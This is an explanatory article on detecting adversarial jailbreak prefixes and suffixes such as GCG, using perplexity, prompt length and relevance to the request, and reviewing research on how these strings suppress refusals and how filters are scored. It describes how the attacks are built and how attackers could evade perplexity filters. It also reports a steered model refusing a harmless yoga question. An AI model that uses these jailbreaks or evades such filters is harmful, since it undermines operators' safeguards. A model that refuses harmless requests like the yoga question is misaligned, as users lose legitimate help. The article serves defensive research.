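# Detecting adversarial prefixes and suffixes by perplexity and by irrelevance to the instruction

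## Adversarial affixes, perplexity and how a detector is scored

An adversarial affix is a string added to a request so that a language model answers what it would otherwise refuse. It is called a prefix if it comes before the request and a suffix if it comes after. Attackers usually find these strings by automated search, which often returns gibberish unrelated to the request. Some detectors look for gibberish by measuring the prompt's perplexity, which is higher when the text is more improbable. Others look for a stretch of the prompt that is irrelevant to the rest, meaning that it is no more likely after this request than after any other.

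### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

The same probabilities can score text that a person wrote. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a sentence about suddenly noticing three guys on the sidewalk, which gets a much higher probability than the same words shuffled. Since the vocabulary includes pieces as small as single letters, even gibberish gets a probability, though a tiny one.

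A model fresh from this kind of training will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore fine-tune it (train it further, on a narrower set of examples) to avoid harmful output, which is usually called safety alignment. The fine-tuned model usually responds to a harmful request with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that". This refusal is also a continuation, which the extra training has made probable after certain requests. The rest of the prompt affects the probabilities too, so an attacker looks for text that shifts them far enough that the model starts its answer by complying instead of apologizing.

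The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Adversarial affixes are one family of jailbreaks. Role-play stories are another, but they are written in ordinary language and have no separable part that a filter could remove.

Whether an affix is a prefix or a suffix matters for detection because a language model calculates each token's probability from the tokens before it. When the model scores a suffix, the request is already in the context, so even a grammatical suffix can look improbable if it changes the subject. The model scores a prefix before it reaches the request, so the prefix's probabilities reflect only whether it resembles language. Any mismatch between the two shows up in the first tokens of the request.

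### From universal triggers to GCG

Adversarial affixes predate chatbots that refuse requests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output when attached to the start or end of any input in a dataset. They attacked text classifiers, reading-comprehension systems and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They replaced each trigger's tokens step by step, using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the model's error.

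Wallace and colleagues cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding a three-word trigger. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. They concluded that longer triggers work better but shorter ones are stealthier. Attackers still face this trade-off when a filter screens their inputs.

Two properties made the triggers a security problem. They were universal, so one person could find a string and share it with anyone, including people with no access to the model's internals. They could also transfer between models, as when a trigger found on the smallest GPT-2 worked on a larger version.

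The 2019 triggers mostly looked like nonsense, but triggers can also be fluent. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) described triggers that fooled classifiers and still looked natural to human readers. Its stated aim was to show that such attacks are harder to detect than the earlier work had implied. It appeared three years before the 2023 papers that proposed perplexity as a filter for chatbots.

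Those papers were a response to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes GCG as a mixture of gradient guidance and random search, built on the 2020 method AutoPrompt. The main change, according to *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023), is that GCG considers replacements for every token of the string at each step, while AutoPrompt considers replacements for only one.

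The 2019 triggers were mostly designed to produce a wrong label or a fixed phrase, while a GCG suffix is designed to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. In the version Jain and colleagues used as their test case, the search ran for 500 steps on two open models and produced a 20-token suffix. Attackers could then use such suffixes against commercial systems like ChatGPT, whose internals they could not inspect.

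The suffixes come out as gibberish because the basic search doesn't reward readable text. Even so, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, still call this family of attacks a standard tool for automated red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

### Perplexity

Perplexity turns "this looks like gibberish" into a number. For a text x of n tokens x₁ … xₙ,

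PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens, log is the natural logarithm, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it. The quantity −log p is the surprise of a token: zero for a token that was certain, and larger the less likely the token was. The formula averages the surprise over the text and then undoes the logarithm.

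Here is the calculation for a phrase of five tokens and for the same five tokens scrambled. The probabilities are invented.

| Ordinary phrase | Probability | Surprise | Scramble | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank | 0.05 | 2.996 | for | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| you | 0.5 | 0.693 | help | 0.002 | 6.215 |
| for | 0.4 | 0.916 | thank | 0.0005 | 7.601 |
| your | 0.25 | 1.386 | your | 0.001 | 6.908 |
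| help | 0.2 | 1.609 | you | 0.0002 | 8.517 |
| **Sum** | | 7.600 | | | 33.846 |
| **Average** | | 1.520 | | | 6.769 |
| **Perplexity** | | exp(1.520) ≈ 4.57 | | | exp(6.769) ≈ 871 |

Every word in the scramble is common and only the order is wrong, yet the perplexity is about 190 times as high. Some papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average surprise. On that scale the two texts score 1.52 and 6.77, so it helps to check which scale a threshold uses.

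A text with a perplexity of k is as hard to predict as a series of choices among k equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If the model gives each colour a probability of one third, any text has a perplexity of 3. If the model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of it was easy to predict.

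Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. In the same textbook, three simple models trained on the same newspaper text predict each word from the previous zero, one or two words. Their perplexities on a single test set are 962, 170 and 109. A filter's threshold is therefore meaningless unless the scoring model is named, and scores from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. This matters in practice because Alon and Kamfonas scored every prompt with GPT-2, while Jain and colleagues tried five chat models.

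Dividing by n makes texts of different lengths comparable, since the raw probability of a text shrinks with every token added. But averaging can hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long ordinary request, so some filters compute perplexity over short windows of the prompt.

### Turning a score into a decision

A perplexity filter flags every prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold T. Lowering T catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, because code, mathematics and misspelt English can have high perplexity too.

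There is no agreed way to set T, the filter's threshold. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without affixes, so that none of those requests would trip the filter. Alon and Kamfonas chose the value that gave their simplest filter the best F2 (defined below). The two rules can give quite different thresholds, and only the second takes harmless prompts into account.

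Suppose that a tester has 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts, and that their perplexities fall as follows (the counts are again invented).

| Perplexity of the prompt | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 70 | 9 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 20 | 36 |
| Below 200 | 10 | 855 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 |

With T at 200, the filter flags 90 attacks and 45 harmless prompts. With T at 1,000, it flags 70 attacks and 9 harmless prompts. We can calculate the usual measures from these counts, writing P for precision and R for the detection rate, which many papers call recall.

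| Measure | Calculation | T = 200 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (R) | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts | 5% | 1% |
| Precision (P) | flagged attacks ÷ all flagged prompts | 66.7% | 88.6% |
| F1 | 2PR ÷ (P + R) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| F2 | 5PR ÷ (4P + R) | 0.84 | 0.73 |

F1 and F2 both combine precision (P) and detection rate (R) into one number between 0 and 1, using the general formula Fβ = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R). A β above 1 gives more weight to the detection rate. The choice of β can change which threshold scores higher. In this example, the higher threshold has a slightly better F1, while the lower one has a clearly better F2. Alon and Kamfonas used β = 2 because they considered missing a real threat worse than rejecting a harmless prompt. An operator with millions of paying customers might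 well judge this differently.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a filter when attacks are rare. The chapter *Logistic Regression*, from the same textbook as the perplexity examples, describes a search for 100 relevant posts among a million. A program that labels every post irrelevant is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100 relevant ones.

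Precision also falls when attacks are rare. If the filter with T at 200 receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, it still catches 90 of them, but it flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, raising 4,995 false alarms. Precision drops from 66.7% to under 2% and F1 from 0.77 to about 0.03, even though the filter is the same. Precision, F1 and F2 from a paper therefore carry over to real traffic only if attacks are about as common there as in the test set, but the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts.

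AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The counts above allow a rough estimate, if two prompts in the same band count as a draw worth half a point:

- Each of the 70 attacks in the top band beats 891 harmless prompts and draws with 9, for 895.5 points.
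- Each of the 20 in the middle band beats 855 and draws with 36, for 873 points.
- Each of the 10 in the bottom band draws with 855, for 427.5 points.

The total is 84,420 points out of a possible 90,000, an AUROC of about 0.94. Even with this high AUROC, an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives would miss 30 of the 100 attacks. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it is best read alongside the detection rate at one stated, low false-positive rate.

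All of these measures count prompts, whereas attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model's answer gives the forbidden content. A filter can miss a suffix without raising the attack success rate, because the model may still refuse. Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by intent rather than effect, arguing that malicious users are worth detecting even when they do not succeed at once. Their detection figures are therefore not directly comparable with another paper's attack success rates.

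### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on who was attacking. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of detectors for doctored images, separate three cases:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the model as if it were unprotected.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but does not have the detector itself. Such an attacker can build a similar one, defeat that, and hope the result transfers.
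- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector with all its parameters and can look for inputs that defeat the model and the detector together.

The limited-knowledge attacker would know that a perplexity filter flags prompts with high perplexity, but not which model computes the score or what the threshold is.

Security researchers more often speak of white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks, made with little or none, and gray-box attacks, which fall in between. NIST uses these terms for knowledge of the whole machine-learning system, so it helps to check whether the attacker in a "black-box" result lacked knowledge of the model, the filter or both.

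An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and many specialists give little weight to any other test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They call success against an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" that is no evidence about later attacks. Their main reason is that existing attacks were developed against existing defences, so an old attack may fail against a new filter simply because nobody has adjusted it yet.

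Jain and colleagues think this standard is too strict for chatbots. They treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the practical goal, since companies like OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret and can keep their filters secret too. They add that an attacker who had a model's parameters would not need an affix, because they could remove the refusals with further training.

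The second argument is a good one when applied to the model. The first depends on how well a filter's details can be kept secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to hide something if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A perplexity filter's threshold is easy to replace, but it is much harder to hide, because anyone who can tell blocked prompts from accepted ones learns a little about it with every attempt.

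## Why optimised affixes are unrelated to the request

### What the search measures

GCG produces gibberish because of how it scores candidate suffixes. It compares many of them at every step, and generating a full answer to each would be slow. Instead, it scores each suffix by how likely it makes a compliant opening, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues explain that a model whose answer begins with compliance often continues to comply.

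Let q be the request, s the suffix and a the opening, with tokens a₁ … aₘ. GCG tries to minimise

L(s) = −log p(a | q, s) = −Σ log p(aⱼ | q, s, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the m tokens of the opening. L is the total surprise of the opening when it comes right after the request and the suffix.

The suffix appears in this formula only as context for the opening. L does not include p(s), the probability of the suffix itself, so a readable suffix and an unreadable one get the same score if they make the opening equally likely. It also does not measure whether s suits q.

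The search then tends to end on an unreadable suffix because there are far more of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of around 20, each token is effectively a choice among 20, which gives about 10²⁶ fluent suffixes. On this rough estimate, only one suffix in 10⁶⁴ is fluent. GCG doesn't draw suffixes at random, but nothing in L steers it towards the fluent ones.

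An optimiser produces readable text only if readability is added as a separate goal, and adding it makes the search less effective at its main goal. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding garbled prompts with nearly the same effect as normal ones. Adding a penalty for improbable text gave prompts with fewer strange tokens, but they imitated the originals less closely, and the search without the penalty gave the better imitation in 70% of comparisons. Attackers can obtain fluent affixes by adding a similar penalty to their searches.

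### Suffixes that work on many requests

Attackers also want suffixes they can reuse. They can make a suffix universal by running the search on several requests at once, then add it to the end of requests that were not part of the search. Such a suffix carries no information about the new request, because the attacker had already settled on its text.

A short calculation shows what this means for a detector. Let p(s) be the probability of the suffix averaged over all requests, each weighted by how common it is:

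p(s) = Σ p(q) · p(s | q)

Dividing both sides by p(s) gives

1 = Σ p(q) · [ p(s | q) / p(s) ]

The ratio in brackets is above 1 if the suffix is more likely after that request than it is on average. Since the ratios average 1, a fixed suffix that fits some requests better than average must fit others worse. It could still fit a narrow group of requests, so an attacker who always asked about the same subject could use a suffix that mentions that subject.

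A suffix optimised for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised about 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single request. They then paired every suffix with 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

If a suffix made for one request depended on what that request is about, it should carry over best to similar requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starting points, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model.

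A suffix's success on a new request depended little on how similar that request was to the one the suffix was made for. Across models, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by 1.04 to 1.9. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success in every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

### Oddness and irrelevance

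A suffix can surprise a language model in two ways. It can be an unlikely string in any context, or it can be a likely enough string that doesn't fit this request. The following identity separates the two:

−log p(s | q) = −log p(s) − PMI(s; q)

The left side is the total surprise of the suffix after the request. The first term on the right is the suffix's oddness, its surprise when we ignore which request it follows. PMI is pointwise mutual information, defined as

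PMI(s; q) = log [ p(s | q) / p(s) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the request and the suffix is the logarithm of the ratio in the previous calculation. It is positive if the request makes the suffix more likely, zero if the request makes no difference, and negative if the request makes the suffix less likely. A suffix is irrelevant if its PMI is zero or less.

*PromptNCE* (2026), which describes a way to estimate PMI with language models, illustrates the two probabilities with a word-association test. The conditional probability of "push" given "shove" is how often people answer "push" when they hear "shove". The overall probability of "push" is how often they give that answer across all cue words. For a suffix s, a detector could estimate the overall probability p(s) by averaging the suffix's probability after many unrelated requests. Scoring the suffix with no request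 would give a cruder estimate.

In this example with invented numbers, the request "Suggest a three-course dinner for six people" has 10 tokens and a total surprise of 30. Each suffix also has 10 tokens.

| Suffix | Oddness | PMI | Surprise after the request | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish: a jumble of unrelated word pieces | 90 | 0 | 90 | exp(120/20) ≈ 403 |
| Fluent, off-topic: "The last ferry leaves the island at noon." | 35 | 0 | 35 | exp(65/20) ≈ 26 |
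| Fluent, on-topic: "Two of the guests do not eat meat." | 35 | 12 | 23 | exp(53/20) ≈ 14 |

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 catches only the gibberish. Catching the ferry sentence too would require a threshold below 26, which would also flag many ordinary prompts. The gibberish and the ferry sentence both have a PMI of 0 with the request, while the sentence about the guests has a PMI of 12, which means that the request makes it about 160,000 times as likely.

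Scoring only the suffix, with the request as context, would not solve the problem. If the on-topic suffix named a rare regional dish, its oddness might be 50 and its PMI 15. Its surprise after the request would then be 35, the same as for the ferry sentence. A detector needs estimates of both p(s) and p(s | q) to tell the two apart.

The same split works for a prefix because PMI(s; q) equals PMI(q; s). The mismatch then raises the surprise of the request instead.

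Real GCG prompts are clearly odd. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of whole prompts from 1 to 5. Harmful requests averaged 4.4 on their own and 2.1 with a GCG suffix. The available ratings don't separate irrelevance from unreadability, because a rater could mark a prompt down for either a change of subject or unreadable text.

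Ji and colleagues also report perplexities of 2.95 without the suffix and 8.29 with it, as scored by Vicuna-13B, the model under attack. Both figures are so low that they are probably logarithms. If so, the suffix raised the prompts' perplexity about 200-fold.

### How the suffixes suppress refusals

Experiments that look inside the model contradict the idea that strange text simply confuses it until it fails to refuse.

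A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. An operation called attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens as it updates a later one. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so any weight on the suffix leaves less for the request.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. The difference defines a direction in activation space. When they erased this direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

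They then used this refusal direction to study a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly in the refusal direction both for the unchanged instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

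The random suffixes, which served as a control, were as long as the adversarial suffix and no more related to the instructions, but they barely affected the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix therefore worked because of its specific tokens.

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads (units that each compute their own set of attention weights) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put most of their weight on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix in place, much of that weight moved to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues warn that this part of their work covers only one model and one suffix.

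Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar pattern in far more data. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. When the researchers blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Most still failed when they also wrote a compliant opening into the answer themselves, so a GCG suffix does more than produce the opening that the search optimised for.

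They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but one attack had failed and the other had succeeded. When they copied the attention results at those fixed tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, the failed attack succeeded in most cases. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model starts its response.

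Ben-Tov and colleagues measured each suffix's dominance, meaning how much of the attention result at the last fixed token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any other kind they tried, including random characters and words, unrelated ordinary text such as a historical fact, style instructions, and handwritten jailbreaks. Since random characters are odd and a historical fact is off-topic, this suggests that oddness and irrelevance are by-products of the search and not the reason GCG suffixes work.

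Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). The trend persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it was not just a side effect of success. However, the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

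The strongest evidence that dominance matters comes from an experiment that reduced it. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled the highest-weighted 1% of attention contributions from the user's message down to a tenth of their original size. They did this for every prompt, including harmless ones, without first checking for a suffix.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
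| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers did not test this defence against an attacker who knew about it.

Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds that the suffix would work on a new request by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. The push predicted success much better than the similarity between the requests did.

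Attention may explain less about prefixes than about suffixes. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compared successful GCG prefixes and suffixes on a Llama model. With a suffix, the later layers put more weight on the adversarial tokens, as earlier work had found. With a prefix, most layers put more weight on the request, and only the early layers gave the adversarial tokens a larger share. The prefixes still worked, so a defence that looks for high attention to a suffix in the later layers could miss them.

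Readable jailbreaks can also have this effect. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that jailbreaks drew attention away from the request both with GCG and with AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable text. In both cases the model was also less confident about the first token of its answer. The paper uses this lower confidence to detect jailbreaks, but calls its explanation preliminary.

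### Whether the gibberish means anything to the model

Several studies suggest that adversarial suffixes have some meaning to the model, as well as an effect on it. The effect doesn't come from adding noise, since noise of the same length doesn't work.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and compared them before and after adding a GCG suffix. Across models, the suffixes consistently moved the activations towards concepts opposed to safety, such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. Any successful jailbreak might do the same, so this result is better evidence of the suffix's effect than of its content.

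Ji and colleagues observed that GCG suffixes often contain recognisable words among the gibberish, and that the model's answers sometimes reflect them. In one of their examples, the suffix included "mathematics" and a word about laughing, and Vicuna answered with a humorous guide based on equations. When the researchers asked Vicuna to paraphrase the whole prompt, it turned the suffix into a readable request for a humorous approach with mathematical concepts.

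They sorted 100 such paraphrases by what the suffix had become:

| What the suffix became | Cases |
|---|---|
| A request for an output format, such as a poem | 25 |
| A request to answer in the style of computer code | 23 |
| A request for a certain tone | 17 |
| A role or scenario | 10 |
| A request to answer in another language | 8 |
| Other (the suffix disappeared) | 17 |

Ji and colleagues tested whether the paraphrases matched the model's behaviour, since a paraphrase could be an invention. They showed people one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts, made from the same harmful request with different suffixes, and asked which prompt had led to the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 68% of the time with summaries instead of paraphrases, and 62% with versions that only had their spelling corrected. The paraphrases therefore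 captured some of the suffixes' effect on Vicuna, but far from all of it. Because Vicuna produced both the paraphrases and the answers, we can't tell from this study whether other models would interpret the suffixes in the same way.

Melamed and colleagues built whole prompts out of gibberish. They took a normal prompt, collected 100 of the model's answers to it, and searched for a garbled prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They call the result an evil twin. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" keeps "aerate soil" and "ways" and includes "két", the Hungarian word for two.

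Evil twins also work on models other than the one used to make them. The researchers gave 100 twins made with Vicuna to a range of models, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers suited the original prompts. Google's Gemini Pro answered 75 of them faithfully, GPT-4 answered 62, and Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest score in the group, with 36. This transfer suggests that the twins do not merely exploit a quirk of Vicuna.

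Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from gibberish. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that a model could translate back into the originals, then asked ordinary questions about the garbled versions. One set of texts described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other set contained 100 simple arithmetic problems. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each original and inserted special characters. The averages for five models not used in the search were as follows.

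| Text the model received | Correct answers, invented facts | Correct answers, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with special characters | 54% | 27% |

The garbled texts did much better than the shuffled ones, so the search had preserved more than a set of keywords. But the garbled texts also contained many of the original words, and these had the most influence on the model's calculations. The results were clearly worse when Duan and colleagues barred the search from using them. Much of what looks like a private language may therefore be ordinary words separated by nonsense.

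The odd-looking tokens can also affect the output, at least in some kinds of string. Duan and colleagues concluded that models filter out the irrelevant tokens. Melamed and colleagues expected the same of evil twins, but found that replacing a single token with a placeholder generally changed the output more in a twin than in a normal prompt. The two teams used different strings and different measures, so both results could be right. Neither result establishes how much the odd-looking tokens contribute in GCG suffixes.

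Models also process gibberish differently from normal text, even when they respond to it sensibly. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes gibberish prompts that make models produce a chosen text. Some contained words related to that text, such as "wiki" in prompts for Wikipedia articles or "title" in prompts for news headlines, but inside the model the gibberish prompts still clustered separately from natural ones. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that a small subset of a model's activations could distinguish optimised prompts from natural language. They also found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data, which helps explain their high perplexity.

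### Meaning and relevance

These findings are compatible with calling a GCG suffix irrelevant, because relevance depends on how the suffix relates to the request. An evil twin has to convey its subject because it is the whole prompt and the search selects it for reproducing the answers. A GCG suffix accompanies the request, so it only has to convey whatever makes the model comply. If Ji and colleagues read the suffixes correctly, this is often an instruction about format, tone or language. Such an instruction means something to the model but would fit almost any request, so its PMI is close to zero.

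High perplexity doesn't rule out meaning either. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a model can use text it could not have predicted, such as a telephone number. A model can therefore assign a very high perplexity to a GCG suffix and still act on it.

Suffixes are less clearly irrelevant when the attacker optimised them for one request. Ji and colleagues suggest that so many of their suffixes turned into requests for code because many of the harmful requests in their dataset were about code. If they are right, a suffix optimised for one request can keep a trace of that request's subject, and its PMI with the request would be somewhat above zero. Universal suffixes should show less of this, since attackers do not optimise them for any one request.

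Harmless additions can be irrelevant in the same sense, which is a larger difficulty for a detector. For example, "Please answer in French" at the end of a question about tax would fit any other question equally well. A detector that flagged all text with a low PMI would flag this suffix too, so it needs a further test, such as whether the prompt is harmful without the flagged text.

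## Perplexity combined with prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas published the first study devoted to perplexity filtering of adversarial suffixes in August 2023, a month after GCG appeared. They compared GCG prompts with a wide range of ordinary ones and found that too many harmless prompts had equally high perplexity. Adding prompt length as a second measurement removed nearly all the false alarms.

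### The prompts

Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code with its default settings on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They picked 67 harmful requests at random from the list supplied with the code and generated 20 suffixes for each, which took 50 hours on one data-centre GPU. Their set has 1,407 prompts, or 21 per request, so it presumably also includes each request with the search's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4.

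The ordinary prompts, about 175,000 in all, came from seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | Instructions for training chat models | 116,862 |
| Open-Platypus | Science and reasoning questions | 24,926 |
| SQuAD v2 | Questions about a passage | 11,873 |
| Instructional code search | Python coding instructions | 10,000 |
| Puffin | Messages from people to GPT-4 | 6,994 |
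| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 3,270 |
| DocRED | Passages of several sentences | 998 |

Only the Puffin messages, 4% of the total, came from conversations with a chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas list this as a limitation and say they would have liked data closer to the full range of real use.

### Which ordinary prompts score high

GPT-2 gave nearly 90% of the GCG prompts a perplexity above 1,000. Apart from the prompts with exclamation marks, all were above 200, and only a few were below 400. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than GCG prompts. These were mostly single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially ones with non-English words, mathematical expressions, code, misspelt English or unusual symbols.

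Short texts can have high perplexity even when they are well written. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. (A PLM is a pretrained language model.) Most texts of fewer than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about Nero scored 77 and the 10-token sentence after it scored 188, but the two together scored 61. The first words of any text are harder to predict because they have little context, and in a short text they make up much of the average.

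Small slips can also raise perplexity. When Wang and colleagues deleted only the last punctuation mark of each text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. People often leave out the final full stop when typing to a chatbot.

Some one-word messages in Puffin, such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue", got no score because the usual software had no earlier token to predict them from. Alon and Kamfonas note that such messages make sense only in a conversation. A filter could score each message with the earlier conversation as context, which would probably make "continue" much less surprising.

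High scores for other languages are partly due to GPT-2's training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that GPT-2's developers deliberately removed non-English web pages from the data and found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested scoring models in a perplexity-based detector of machine-written text. Using GPT-2 instead of GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data, weakened the detector on multilingual text and raised its false-positive rate by about 6 percentage points. The effect may differ in size for adversarial affixes, since detecting them is a different task.

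A better scoring model would not solve the problem for every kind of prompt. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content with naturally high perplexity, and warns that there may be no single threshold that suits all topics.

### Why length helps

Two or three unexpected words are enough to give a short phrase a very high perplexity. A long prompt reaches the same perplexity only if most of its tokens are unexpected, which is rare in ordinary writing. GCG prompts are never very short, because each one contains a full request and a suffix.

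The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* repeated part of the study and modelled how the two parts combine. If the request q has n tokens, the suffix s has m tokens, and the request does not affect the suffix's probability, then

log PPL(q, s) ≈ [ n · log PPL(q) + m · log PPL(s) ] / (n + m)

The last condition is the same as a PMI of zero. The post's author calls it a big assumption, but the model fitted well. The model used an average request of 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and an average suffix of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. Simulated prompts with these averages and some random variation almost exactly overlapped the real GCG prompts in a chart of length against perplexity.

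With those averages, the formula gives a whole prompt of 42.5 tokens a perplexity of about 1,730. The table compares this prompt with two harmless prompts, whose figures are invented. Total surprise is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity.

| Prompt | Tokens | Perplexity | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message with odd words | 4 | 5,000 | 34 |
| Average GCG prompt | 42.5 | 1,730 | 317 |
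| Long ordinary prompt | 200 | 30 | 680 |

A filter would rank the short message as the most suspicious of these prompts if it used perplexity, and the long ordinary prompt if it used total surprise. The GCG prompt stands out only because its perplexity is so high for its length, so a detector needs both perplexity and length.

### The classifier

Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length with LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the two numbers, such as whether the perplexity is above 700 or the prompt has more than 25 tokens. LightGBM fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up all the trees' outputs to get a score. A threshold on perplexity can only divide prompts into high and low, but the trees can mark off a region, such as high perplexity combined with moderate length.

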